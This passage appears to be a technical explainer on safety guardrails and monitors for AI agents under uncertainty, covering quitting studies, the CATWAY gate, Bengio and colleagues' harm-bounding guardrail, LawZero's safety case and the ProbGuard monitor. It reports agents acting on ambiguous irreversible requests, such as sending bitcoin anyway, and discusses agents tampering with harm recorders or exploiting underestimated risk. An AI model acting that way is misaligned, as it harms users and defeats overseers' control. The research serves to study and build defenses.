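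Outside such puzzles, someone has to estimate the probabilities. Ding and colleagues let the same model answer 1,000 factual questions either from memory or after looking up a document, with the reward for a lookup again discounted. The model's stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an average error of 0.618. Correcting it with questions whose answers were known cut the error to 0.029. Putting the corrected confidence in the prompt raised the average reward only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

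In the third task, the agent had to read a data file whose name only hinted at its format. It could test the format first or run its code straight away to see whether it worked, and either step reduced the reward. After ordinary training, the agent always tested first, even when running the code would have reduced the reward less. An agent trained with estimated probabilities in its prompt sometimes ran the code without testing. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the ordinarily trained agent, and the gain was statistically significant at two of the four penalty levels.

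Misleading probabilities led to a lower reward than uninformative ones. When Ding and colleagues replaced the probabilities with ones that put 95% on a wrong format, the reward fell to 0.203, compared with 0.251 when they gave every format equal probability.

### Stopping too early and too late

GPT-4o commits prematurely when it opens a door after one growl. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in other models, including newer ones. In each run, an agent made 50 choices about which of two helpers should answer an arithmetic question. One helper was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the agent could see each helper's record so far. GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B usually settled on one helper within the first few rounds and stayed with it. In many runs, they settled on the less accurate helper.

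A few rounds give far too little evidence to tell which helper is better. After one question each, the worse helper has the better record 20% of the time, and the two are tied half the time. A standard formula that adds a bonus for rarely tried options, as POMCP does, mostly found the better helper. In larger experiments, telling agents to balance trying new helpers against using good ones often worked worse than picking helpers at random.

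This experiment doesn't show whether the agents read too much into a few results, which is a fault in the belief, or saw no value in collecting more. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), where agents uncover parts of a handwritten digit before naming it, the fault seems more likely to be in the belief. Several agents named a digit after seeing very little of it, and the researchers suspect that a familiar stroke made them too sure. Search agents have a similar problem. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier finding that agents trained by trial and reward answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

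Agents also look for too long, and this error is easier to attribute to the decision rule. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) compares an agent before and after training on a task with 14 candidates and a deduction for each inspection. Both versions found the same leading candidate early and eventually chose it. The trained agent stopped after eight inspections, had 27 deducted and finished with 66.29. The untrained agent inspected all 14, had 134 deducted and finished with −40.71.

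In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept searching after judging their own search results useless. The researchers tried several ways of telling them when to stop, mainly on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Telling Qwen3-8B that it could answer without evidence made it stop sooner, but it stopped even when more searching would have helped. When a source failed three times and then recovered, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Stating a budget made agents stop at the deadline. Every model did better when an external program enforced the stopping rule than when the prompt stated it.

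As with confidence thresholds, that is a good reason to enforce a stopping rule outside the model, although an outside program can't correct a wrong belief.

### Quitting as a fallback action

If looking further is impossible or unsafe, the agent needs a fallback that ends the task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested quitting as this fallback with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks whose instructions leave out something important. In one task, the user wants to send all their bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses and a transfer can't be reversed.

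Each model ran under three prompts. The first didn't mention quitting, the second allowed it, and the third specified when the model had to quit. Another language model scored safety from 0 (severe harm is likely) to 3 (almost no risk).

| Model | Quitting not mentioned | Quitting allowed | Told when to quit | Share of tasks quit when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 1.46 | 2.22 | 72% |
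| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 8% |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 25% |

Permission alone raised the average by 0.17, and explicit instructions raised it by 0.40. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act". In their bitcoin example, an agent with permission to quit noticed that the two addresses made the request ambiguous, then sent the money to the first one anyway. Its error was in choosing to act despite the uncertainty it had recognized. With explicit instructions, the agent stopped and asked which address to use.

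The average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03, also on a scale from 0 to 3. But it had little room to fall, because it averaged 1.0 without any mention of quitting, and a score of 1 means that the agent had only a small chance of having done the task. Some models' scores fell further, such as GPT-4o's, which dropped from 1.16 to 0.85. Since every task was designed to be risky, the study can't show how often these agents would abandon a clear and harmless request.

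The instructions, which contain no probability, require the agent to quit if it can't rule out negative consequences for any available action, or if it needs more information to act safely. They also forbid quitting while some action is definitely safe or the agent can safely find out more. This sensibly makes quitting the last option.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is as strict as the shields that would never let an agent open either door. The models quit only a quarter of the tasks on average, which suggests they applied a looser standard of their own. A stated threshold would be easier to audit if the agent had a usable probability to compare with it.

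### A gate that can also ask

Quitting is unnecessary when a question to the user would solve the problem. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a gate that decides, before a robot uses each of its skills, whether to execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse. The gate estimates the probabilities that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The designer sets a loss for taking each action in each of these cases.

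| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gate chooses the action with the lowest expected loss. Suppose an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe. The expected loss is 20(1 − p) for executing it and p + 2(1 − p) for asking. These are equal at p = 18/19, so the robot must be almost 95% sure that the instruction is clear before executing it. If the instruction could only be clear or ambiguous, 83% is enough. The confidence threshold therefore depends on what could go wrong, which avoids the problem of using one limit for every question.

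When all four possibilities are open, the gate executes an instruction only if

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe).

Each weight is the extra loss from executing instead of asking.

### When ten votes act as a switch

The agent needs probabilities, but many commercial models don't provide the ones they assign to their own words. One way to estimate probabilities is to ask the model the same question ten times and count how often it gives each answer. Derner tried this with three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. All ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model and setting.

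Ten votes out of ten don't justify certainty, so the method adds a small number ν to the count for each of the four possibilities. After ten votes for "clear", the probability of "clear" is (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν), and each other possibility gets ν / (10 + 4ν). The rule above then requires 10 + ν > 25ν, so the gate executes the instruction only if ν is below 0.417.

Derner fitted ν on household instructions. Gemma without reasoning got a value of 0.447, and the next lower value he tried was 0.398.

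| ν | P(clear) | P(each other possibility) | Right-hand side of the rule | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.398 | 89.7% | 3.4% | 0.858 | Execute |
| 0.447 | 88.6% | 3.8% | 0.948 | Ask |

A change of about one percentage point in the estimate reverses the decision for every instruction with a unanimous "clear" vote. Gemma's votes were unanimous for nearly every clear instruction, and a gate based on votes alone never executed a clear instruction. The same happened with Claude Haiku without reasoning. The gate was applying a fixed rule to ask whenever the vote was "clear", instead of weighing probabilities.

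The agent's beliefs at the two doors are also coarse, jumping from 85% to 97%, but they are the correct probabilities given what it has heard. Ten votes can give the same result for an easy instruction and a doubtful one, and the gate then passes both or blocks both, whatever the value of ν.

Caution was reasonable on the household instructions, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. Derner then applied the gate, with the same ν, to an assembly cell and a delivery robot. All 42 unanimous "clear" votes there were right, but the gate still triggered a question for every one. Its average loss per instruction was 0.271, whereas it would have been 0.039 with ν at 0.398.

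CATWAY combines the votes with the model's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky an instruction is. A statistical model fitted on 432 labelled household instructions turns the votes and ratings into probabilities, so two instructions with unanimous votes can get different answers. Gemma's average loss in the two new settings fell to 0.028.

Across all three models, with and without reasoning, CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. For any one model and setting, that is consistent with a true rate of unsafe execution of up to 2.1%. But CATWAY also asked more questions, and executed 72% of clear household instructions, compared with 92% when the model chose an action itself. Derner tested only the models' decisions on written instructions, with scripted replies to their questions, and did not have a robot carry them out.

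| Method | Model calls per decision | Loss, household | Loss, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the action | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 |
| Model chooses after reading the loss table | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 |
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 |
| Conformal rule on the votes | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 |

The conformal rule, which works much like KnowNo's, performed as well as CATWAY in the new settings because it executes an instruction whenever "clear" is the only answer left in its set. It doesn't require an estimate of how likely a unanimous vote is to be wrong.

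Showing the model the loss table also worked fairly well. Outside the household tests, CATWAY did significantly better than this for only two of the six combinations of model and setting, Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna without reasoning. With reasoning, all three models matched or nearly matched the gate, which suggests that they can apply a stated decision rule. These three models are recent but small. GPT-5, the newest of the larger models in these studies, still settled on a helper too early and, when merely allowed to quit, did so in fewer than 1% of tasks.

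## A guardrail that blocks actions whose probability of harm is too high

The Verona shield needs a rule template from an expert, and CATWAY's designer had to list in advance what could be wrong with an instruction. An AI system that works in many settings could cause harm in ways nobody has listed. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general guardrail, a separate system that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and rejects the action if the estimate is above a limit C.

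An action's probability of harm depends on how the world works, which the guardrail has to learn from data. Bengio and colleagues call each candidate model of the world a theory. A theory gives the probability of every possible observation and, for any action, the probability of harm. One of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. The aim is to use the data to calculate an upper bound on the true probability of harm.

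### Three theories about a server

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's computers proposes to shut down an old server. Harm here means that the shutdown disrupts a service. Three theories were equally likely at first, and the evidence so far has changed their probabilities as follows.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing uses the server | 70% | 1% | 0.007 |
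| The payroll program uses it | 26% | 20% | 0.052 |
| The phone system needs it | 4% | 90% | 0.036 |

The products add up to an average risk of 9.5%, so a guardrail that limits the average risk to 10% would allow the shutdown. But if the phone system needs the server, the true risk is 90%.

To avoid this mistake, Bengio and colleagues use the probability of harm under the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Using the highest probability under any theory would block nearly every action, because there is almost always some far-fetched theory under which an action is disastrous. They prove two results about how to choose a theory that is pessimistic but plausible.

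### Independent data

Their Proposition 3.3 covers data that are independent draws from one unchanging source. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product in the last column and uses that theory's probability of harm. In symbols, let H be harm, x the action and its context, D the data and τ* the true theory. Once there are enough data,

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D),

where τ̃ is the theory that maximises P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D).

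The proof relies on the true theory eventually becoming the most probable one as independent data accumulate, provided that its prior (its probability before any data) was above zero. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if its probability of harm is higher.

In the example, the payroll theory has the largest product, so the estimate is 20% and the guardrail blocks the shutdown. The estimate would still be far too low if the phone theory were true, because that theory is not yet the most probable. The proposition guarantees that such underestimates eventually stop, but it doesn't give a time by which they will.

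### Data that depend on what came before

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its own choices affect what it sees next. As a result, the true theory may never become the most probable, but it is unlikely ever to become very improbable.

The two-door problem shows why. At the start, the agent gives the tiger's true side a probability of 0.5, and 1 divided by that probability is 2. After one growl, this quantity is 1/0.85 with probability 0.85 and 1/0.15 with probability 0.15, so its average is 1 + 1, which is still 2. Bengio and colleagues prove that the quantity never rises on average, whatever the data. They compare it to a share price that gives the buyer no expected profit. Such a price has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value.

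With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability therefore never falls below δ times its prior. In the server example, each theory's prior is one-third and δ is 0.1, so there is at least a 90% chance that the true theory's probability never falls below 3.3%.

The guardrail uses this fact to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let K be the set of theories it keeps and P(τ*) the prior of the true theory. Proposition 4.5 states that if α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

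P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ the highest P(H | x, τ, D) among the theories τ in K.

| α | Theories kept | Estimated risk | Shutdown allowed at C = 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.27 | Unused | 1% | Yes |
| Above 0.04, up to 0.27 | Unused, payroll | 20% | No |
| 0.04 or below | All three | 90% | No |

For a 90% guarantee, δ is 0.1 and α must be below 0.033, so the guardrail keeps all three theories and blocks the shutdown. With an α of 0.3, it would allow the shutdown, but δ would have to be above 0.9, so the guarantee would hold with less than 10% probability.

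More evidence can change the decision. Suppose the agent checks a month of network logs and finds no traffic to the server. If the probability of finding no traffic is 90% when nothing uses the server, 2% when payroll does and 1% when the phones do, the probabilities of the three theories become 99.1%, 0.8% and 0.06%. With α at 0.03, only the first theory remains, so the estimated risk is 1% and the guardrail allows the shutdown.

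The prior of the true theory determines how small α must be. A designer who doesn't know which theory is true can use the smallest prior of any theory. This is easy with three theories, but with a million equally likely ones, α would have to be below one in ten million for a 90% guarantee, and the guardrail would keep many theories that the data hardly support.

A small α can also help the guardrail stop an agent from tampering with the system that records harm, which would let harm occur without appearing in the data. A theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm fit the data equally well until the recorder first fails. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until then, so it can block the first tampering attempt if the theory about actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

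### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas in a simulated game with ten actions. Each action has ten features, which are either 0 or 1, and a hidden list determines which features earn a point. An action's average reward is the number of points its features earn, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes, which counts as a death. The threshold is the average reward of the best action, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. The researchers intended this to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. An action whose average reward equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time, and one whose average is 1.3 points lower does so about 10% of the time.

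The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, learns from its rewards, and tends to choose actions it expects to bring high rewards. A game lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every action. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 games at several values of C.

| Guardrail | What it compares with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3.3 | Risk under the theory with the largest product | Very cautious, although the data were not independent |
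| Proposition 4.5 | Highest risk among plausible theories | Depended strongly on α |
| Average | Average risk over all theories | No deaths at low C, frequent deaths at higher C |
| Cheating | True risk | Almost no deaths at low C, many at C = 0.1 |

With α close to 0, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and deaths were frequent. In between, it did sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse than the guardrail that used the average. The experiment gives little practical reason to prefer the pessimistic method to averaging. Its advantage is the guarantee, which here requires an α below about 0.0001 to hold with 90% probability.

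The cheating guardrail used the true risks, but deaths still occurred at C = 0.1 because the limit applies to each action separately. Taking 25 actions with a 10% risk each would give a 93% chance of death. To keep the risk for the whole game at or below 10%, C would have to be about 0.004.

To check how often the estimates were too low, the researchers also had an agent choose actions at random, with no guardrail and no deaths, and compared the Proposition 4.5 estimates with the true risks. Even at large values of α, the estimate was at or above the true risk more often than the theory guarantees. But among actions with a true risk of 50%, large values of α usually gave estimates that were too low. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less. A designer who checked only how often the guardrail overestimated risk overall would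 miss the underestimates for dangerous actions.

### From a theorem to a working guardrail

Excessive caution is one of six open problems listed by Bengio and colleagues. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and the results don't limit how much this hampers the agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

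Three of the problems are about computation. In a realistic setting, the guardrail can't list every theory, calculate each one's probability and search for the most pessimistic one before each action. A complete theory of the world would also be too large to use, so the researchers would like bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong. They hope to train neural networks to do much of this computation quickly.

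Another problem is how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into an event that can be assigned a probability. The last problem is that a neural network would add error to the estimates. An agent that proposes many actions may find the ones whose risk the network underestimates. The theorems assume exact probabilities, so they don't protect against this.

### When none of the theories is true

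Both propositions require the true theory to be among the candidates and to have a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that nobody can check this condition without already knowing that the system's model of the world is good enough, and that knowing this is most of the safety problem the guarantee was meant to solve. The online forum LessWrong automatically rejected this note under its ban on AI-written posts.

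The note is a weak source, but the original paper gives the objection solid support. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior weight are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time (the paper uses a general figure, and 60% is one case). Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A lead of ten heads makes the system 98% sure of the 60% theory, and a lead of ten tails makes it 98% sure of the 40% theory. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, one side leads by ten or more in over a third of cases. The system's belief never settles, and it will repeatedly be almost certain of each false theory.

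If heads means harm, the true risk is 50%. When tails lead by ten, a guardrail with α at 0.05 keeps only the theory that puts the chance of heads at 40%, so it underestimates the risk. In the server example, the same problem would arise if the machine controlled the building's fire doors and no theory included them. After the clean network log, the guardrail would estimate the risk at 1% and approve the shutdown.

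Bengio and colleagues note that when the data are independent and the true theory is not among the candidates, probability moves to the candidates closest to the truth. This is only a partial remedy, because "closest" means best at predicting the observations, and a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

The nearest thing to a reply comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) still assume that a correct model is among the candidates, but they defend this assumption by making the set extremely broad. A model can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which they argue is enough to express every known scientific model.

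This makes the guarantee more credible, because it is more plausible that the true theory is on the list, but it does not give that theory much weight. The prior strongly favours short descriptions. If it halves with every extra bit, a theory that takes 100 more bits to describe starts with about 10³⁰ times less weight. For Proposition 4.5 to hold when that theory is true, α must be smaller by the same factor, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

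### LawZero's safety case

The 2026 paper presents a safety case for the predictor that would supply a guardrail's probabilities. A safety case is a structured argument that a system would be safe under stated conditions. The worry is that a predictor with its own goals might deliberately report a low risk for a harmful action.

LawZero calls its design Scientist AI. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training rewards the predictor for matching the probabilities that follow from the data, never for what happens after someone uses its answers. A separate program decides which answers to release.

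That program withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would multiply the predicted odds of harm by a set factor or more. This differs from a fixed limit such as C. With a factor of 2, it would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, but release one that raised it from 30% to 45%, because the odds in the second case rise by a factor of only 1.9. The rule also assumes that withholding is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where silence is risky need a separate analysis.

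The safety case sets a different limit for the whole period of use, because many acceptable answers can add up to a serious risk. For example, 100 answers that each multiply the odds of harm by 1.01 could together multiply them by 2.7. The safety case assumes that the ideal predictor would stay within the overall limit, and leaves the method of enforcing it, such as a risk budget, to future work.

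The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, defined as one that would break the overall limit even behind the guardrail. The theorem sorts predictors into bands according to how well they do on the training objective. It then states that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ R × M.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and M is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and M were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

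The safety case depends on whether R and M are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They give this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. One mistaken belief that a certain kind of message is harmless could cause thousands of these errors at once. They argue that M is small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Neither R nor M can be calculated in practice, but tests that found many dangerous predictors in one band would show that R is not small.

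The 2024 result, Proposition 4.5, limits the true probability of harm, while the theorem in the safety case uses the probability that an ideal reasoner would calculate from the same data. If the data contain no sign of a danger, the ideal reasoner may miss it too. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says that it does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on the predictor.

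LawZero's theoretical work is further along than its software. The safety case specifies what preparing the training data must achieve, but contains no finished algorithm for doing it. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the organisation had about 40 staff and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

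### Learning one agent's habits

A guardrail for a single task can use a much simpler model. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) models how a particular agent tends to behave, using recordings of its earlier runs, called traces. The monitor steps in when the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold θ.

ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. It counts how often each combination followed another in the traces and turns the counts into probabilities. For the household tasks, it first adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that those missing from the traces don't get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

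Suppose that an agent in the kitchen with the stove on turns it off 60% of the time, which ends the task safely, and otherwise leaves the room. Once outside, it returns 70% of the time and stays away too long 30% of the time. Let k be the chance of an eventual unsafe outcome from inside the kitchen and m the chance from outside. Then

k = 0.4m and m = 0.3 + 0.7k,

which gives k = 17% and m = 42%. The chance of staying safe is therefore 83% inside and 58% outside. With θ at 0.9, the monitor steps in while the agent is still in the kitchen. With θ at 0.7, it waits until the agent leaves, and with θ at 0.5, it doesn't step in until the agent has already been away too long.

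This threshold applies to the rest of the run, unlike C in the exploding bandit. If the chain is correct and stopping is itself safe, stopping the agent whenever its chance of staying safe is below 90% keeps the total risk at or below 10%. Stopping isn't safe if, for example, the stove is still on.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt and let it continue.

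| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stopping rule prevented most unsafe runs, but also cut the number of completed tasks by more than four-fifths. Warning the agent led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at θ = 0.5. But 14.1% of the runs with warnings were still unsafe, more than the 10% one might expect from the threshold, because the agent could continue after a warning.

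The researchers also tested the monitor on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. The monitor warned before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its earliest warning came 15.8 seconds ahead. In three of the seven scenarios, however, the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one of those it came only 0.01 seconds ahead, less than the 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to run. Raising θ to 0.7 produced a warning 38.7 seconds ahead in one scenario, but it also produced false alarms on every safe drive, so the earlier warning doesn't show that the monitor can tell dangerous drives from safe ones at that setting.

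Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 traces. To be 95% confident that the predicted chance of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true one, they would have needed 185 to 1,016 traces for the driving scenarios. For the household tasks, a stronger guarantee with the same margin would have taken 530 to about 100,000 traces. Even with enough traces to meet these guarantees, a predicted 90% chance of staying safe could be 80%, which is twice the intended risk.

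More traces also wouldn't correct a poor choice of which facts to record. If the chain records that the stove is on but not how much water is left in the pot, it gives the same risk for a full pot and one about to boil dry.

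## The same 10% limit written in different ways

A designer who wants to keep an agent's chance of error to at most 10% can write the limit in at least four ways, and a policy that meets one may break another. Suppose the agent plays ten rounds of the Tiger problem, opens one door in each, and continues even if it meets the tiger. It hears correctly 85% of the time and knows this, so the probabilities it assigns to the tiger's location are correct. In the formulas, h is everything the agent has heard in the current round.

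- Belief threshold at every act: P(treasure behind the door | h) ≥ 0.9 at each opening. Whenever the agent opens a door, it must be at least 90% sure that the door hides the treasure.
- Average success rate: P(treasure behind the door | the agent opens it) ≥ 0.9. Of all the doors the agent opens, at least 90% must hide the treasure.
- Limit on the whole run: P(tiger at any of the ten openings) ≤ 0.1. The agent may meet the tiger in at most 10% of ten-door runs.
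- Worst-case ban: P(tiger at any of the ten openings) = 0. The agent must never meet the tiger.

### Ten doors under four rules

The table applies each rule to four policies.

| How sure the agent is when it opens | Belief threshold | Average success rate | Whole run | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% for four doors, 97% for six | Broken (15% risk at four doors) | Met (7.8% errors) | Broken (57%) | Broken |
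| 97% for all ten | Met | Met (3.0%) | Broken (26%) | Broken |
| 97% for two, 99.5% for eight | Met | Met (1.0%) | Met (9.98%) | Broken |
| 99.5% for all ten | Met | Met (0.5%) | Met (5.3%) | Broken |

The 7.8% in the first row is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 3.0%.

The number of doors matters only for the whole-run limit. An agent that opens each door when it is 97% sure can open three doors within a 10% limit, because the total risk is 8.8% after three and 11.5% after four. At 99.5% it can open 19 doors, and at 99.9%, which requires a lead of four growls, it can open 108. Each extra growl of lead takes about 1.5 more listens per door and allows about six times as many doors.

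The ban prevents the agent from ever opening a door, because no number of growls can make it certain which door hides the tiger. An agent that only listens meets the ban, the belief threshold and the whole-run limit, but its success rate is undefined because it never opens a door.

A policy can also meet the whole-run limit while breaking the belief threshold. Suppose the agent has to open one door and may listen at most four times. It opens as soon as one side leads by two, and guesses if neither does after four listens. It guesses in 6.5% of runs, with a 50% risk of error, and has a 3.0% risk in the rest. Its overall risk is 0.065 × 50% + 0.935 × 3.0%, or 6.1%, which is within the 10% limit.

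### Limits on a total

Learning methods that can handle only expected totals can still enforce a whole-run limit. In Mestres and colleagues' conversion for a limit δ over n steps, each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/n to a running total, each safe step subtracts δ/n, and the expected total must not exceed zero. With ten openings and a 10% limit, meeting the tiger adds 0.99 and finding the treasure subtracts 0.01. The expected total is then the expected number of errors minus 0.1, so keeping it at or below zero limits the chance of any error to at most 10%.

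The converted rule is slightly stricter than the original. The policy in the third row of the table has a 9.98% chance of at least one error, so it meets the whole-run limit. But it averages 0.104 errors per run, because a few runs contain two, and so it breaks the converted rule. The conversion also assumes that later steps count as much as earlier ones. If the designer discounts later steps, the chance of an error can slightly exceed 10% unless they also reduce the δ/n share.

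Another option is to cap the expected number of openings that the agent makes when it is less than 90% sure. Zhitnikov and Indelman show that setting a cap of this kind to zero reproduces a limit on every belief. Any higher cap allows some risky openings.

A worst-case rule can leave an allowance too. In one form listed by Wachi and colleagues, the total safety cost of a run must stay at or below a set amount with probability 1. If each meeting with the tiger adds 1 to this total and the allowance is 1, the agent may open doors until it first meets the tiger, and then may only listen. This limits the damage in each run but not the share of runs in which damage occurs. An agent that guessed a door in every round would use up its allowance in 99.9% of ten-round runs.

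*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares an allowance of this kind with a cap on expected damage. In its example, each move to the left earns a point and does one unit of damage, and the agent chooses when to stop. Under a strict allowance of five, the best policy moves left exactly five times. If the cap of five applies to expected damage instead, the best policy moves left with probability 5/6 each time. The damage averages five but exceeds five in a third of runs and reaches ten or more in about one run in six.

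### PCTL, a notation for automatic checking

To have a program check a limit, engineers need a notation with exact rules. They often use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. It is a temporal logic, meaning its formulas describe how events unfold over time.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) sets out the grammar of PCTL. Formulas are built from facts that are true or false in each state, such as "tiger", which is true when the agent has just met the tiger. The symbols ¬ (not) and ∧ (and) combine these facts. X means "at the next step", U means "until", and U≤n means "until, within n steps". P sets a limit on the probability that events follow the described course. The paper uses PCTL because the designer can trade safety against progress by changing that limit.

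The whole-run limit can take either of these forms:

P≤0.1 [F tiger]

P≥0.9 [¬tiger U done]

F means "at some point", and "done" marks the end of the tenth round. The first formula requires the chance of ever meeting the tiger to be at most 10%. The second requires at least a 90% chance of finishing all ten rounds without meeting it. An agent that listens forever satisfies the first formula but not the second.

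*Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) gives a version with a time limit, in which the probability of no failure within 10 steps must be at least 90%. In the Tiger problem, listening counts as a step. An agent that waits for a lead of three needs at least four steps per door, so a 10-step limit would cover at most two of its ten openings.

The worst-case ban is written P≤0 [F tiger]. The basic grammar has no operator for an average success rate, the ratio of correct openings to all openings.

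The belief threshold needs an extra step, because P in PCTL is a probability calculated from the model and not the agent's own belief. One solution is to treat each belief as a state and define facts about it. In *Planning with SiMBA* (2022), a fact such as "in the loading bay" is true when the robot's belief gives it at least a chosen probability. The paper describes a problem with negating such facts. If "in the danger zone" means "at least 90% likely to be in the danger zone", a rule requiring the robot to be "not in the danger zone" would accept a robot that is 89% likely to be there. The designer needs a separate fact, "at least 90% likely to be outside the danger zone".

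*Distribution Temporal Logic* (2013) introduced an earlier logic for beliefs, motivated partly by measures of uncertainty such as entropy. With two doors, being at least 90% sure is the same as having an entropy of at most 0.47 bits. Entropy is more useful when there are many possible states and the designer wants to limit the agent's overall uncertainty.

One probability limit can also contain another. For example, P≥0.9 [G P≤0.05 [X tiger]], where G means "at every step", requires at least a 90% chance that the agent never reaches a point where its next step has more than a 5% risk of leading to the tiger. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) defines a part of PCTL that allows this nesting and gives an algorithm to find policies that satisfy such formulas.

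### What a checker can settle

Probabilistic model checkers, such as PRISM and Storm, calculate whether a model satisfies a formula. This is easy if the designer has already chosen the policy "open at a lead of three". The agent only has to remember its current lead and the number of doors opened, so the model is small and the checker can confirm the 5.3% risk.

Finding out whether any policy meets a limit is harder. Modeling the Tiger problem as an ordinary Markov decision process gives a misleading result of zero risk, because the checker includes policies that can see the tiger. The tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) explains that the model must restrict the policy to what the agent observes. Storm then explores some of the beliefs the agent could reach. In the tutorial's example, this takes much longer than checking the fully visible version.

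*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) notes that when the state is hidden and the formula has no time limit, the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every case correctly. Researchers therefore approximate the answer from a finite set of beliefs or consider only policies with limited memory.

### Reaching the goal through safe beliefs

A robot usually has to achieve something as well as avoid danger. Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018), in *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, combine the two requirements by defining two sets of beliefs:

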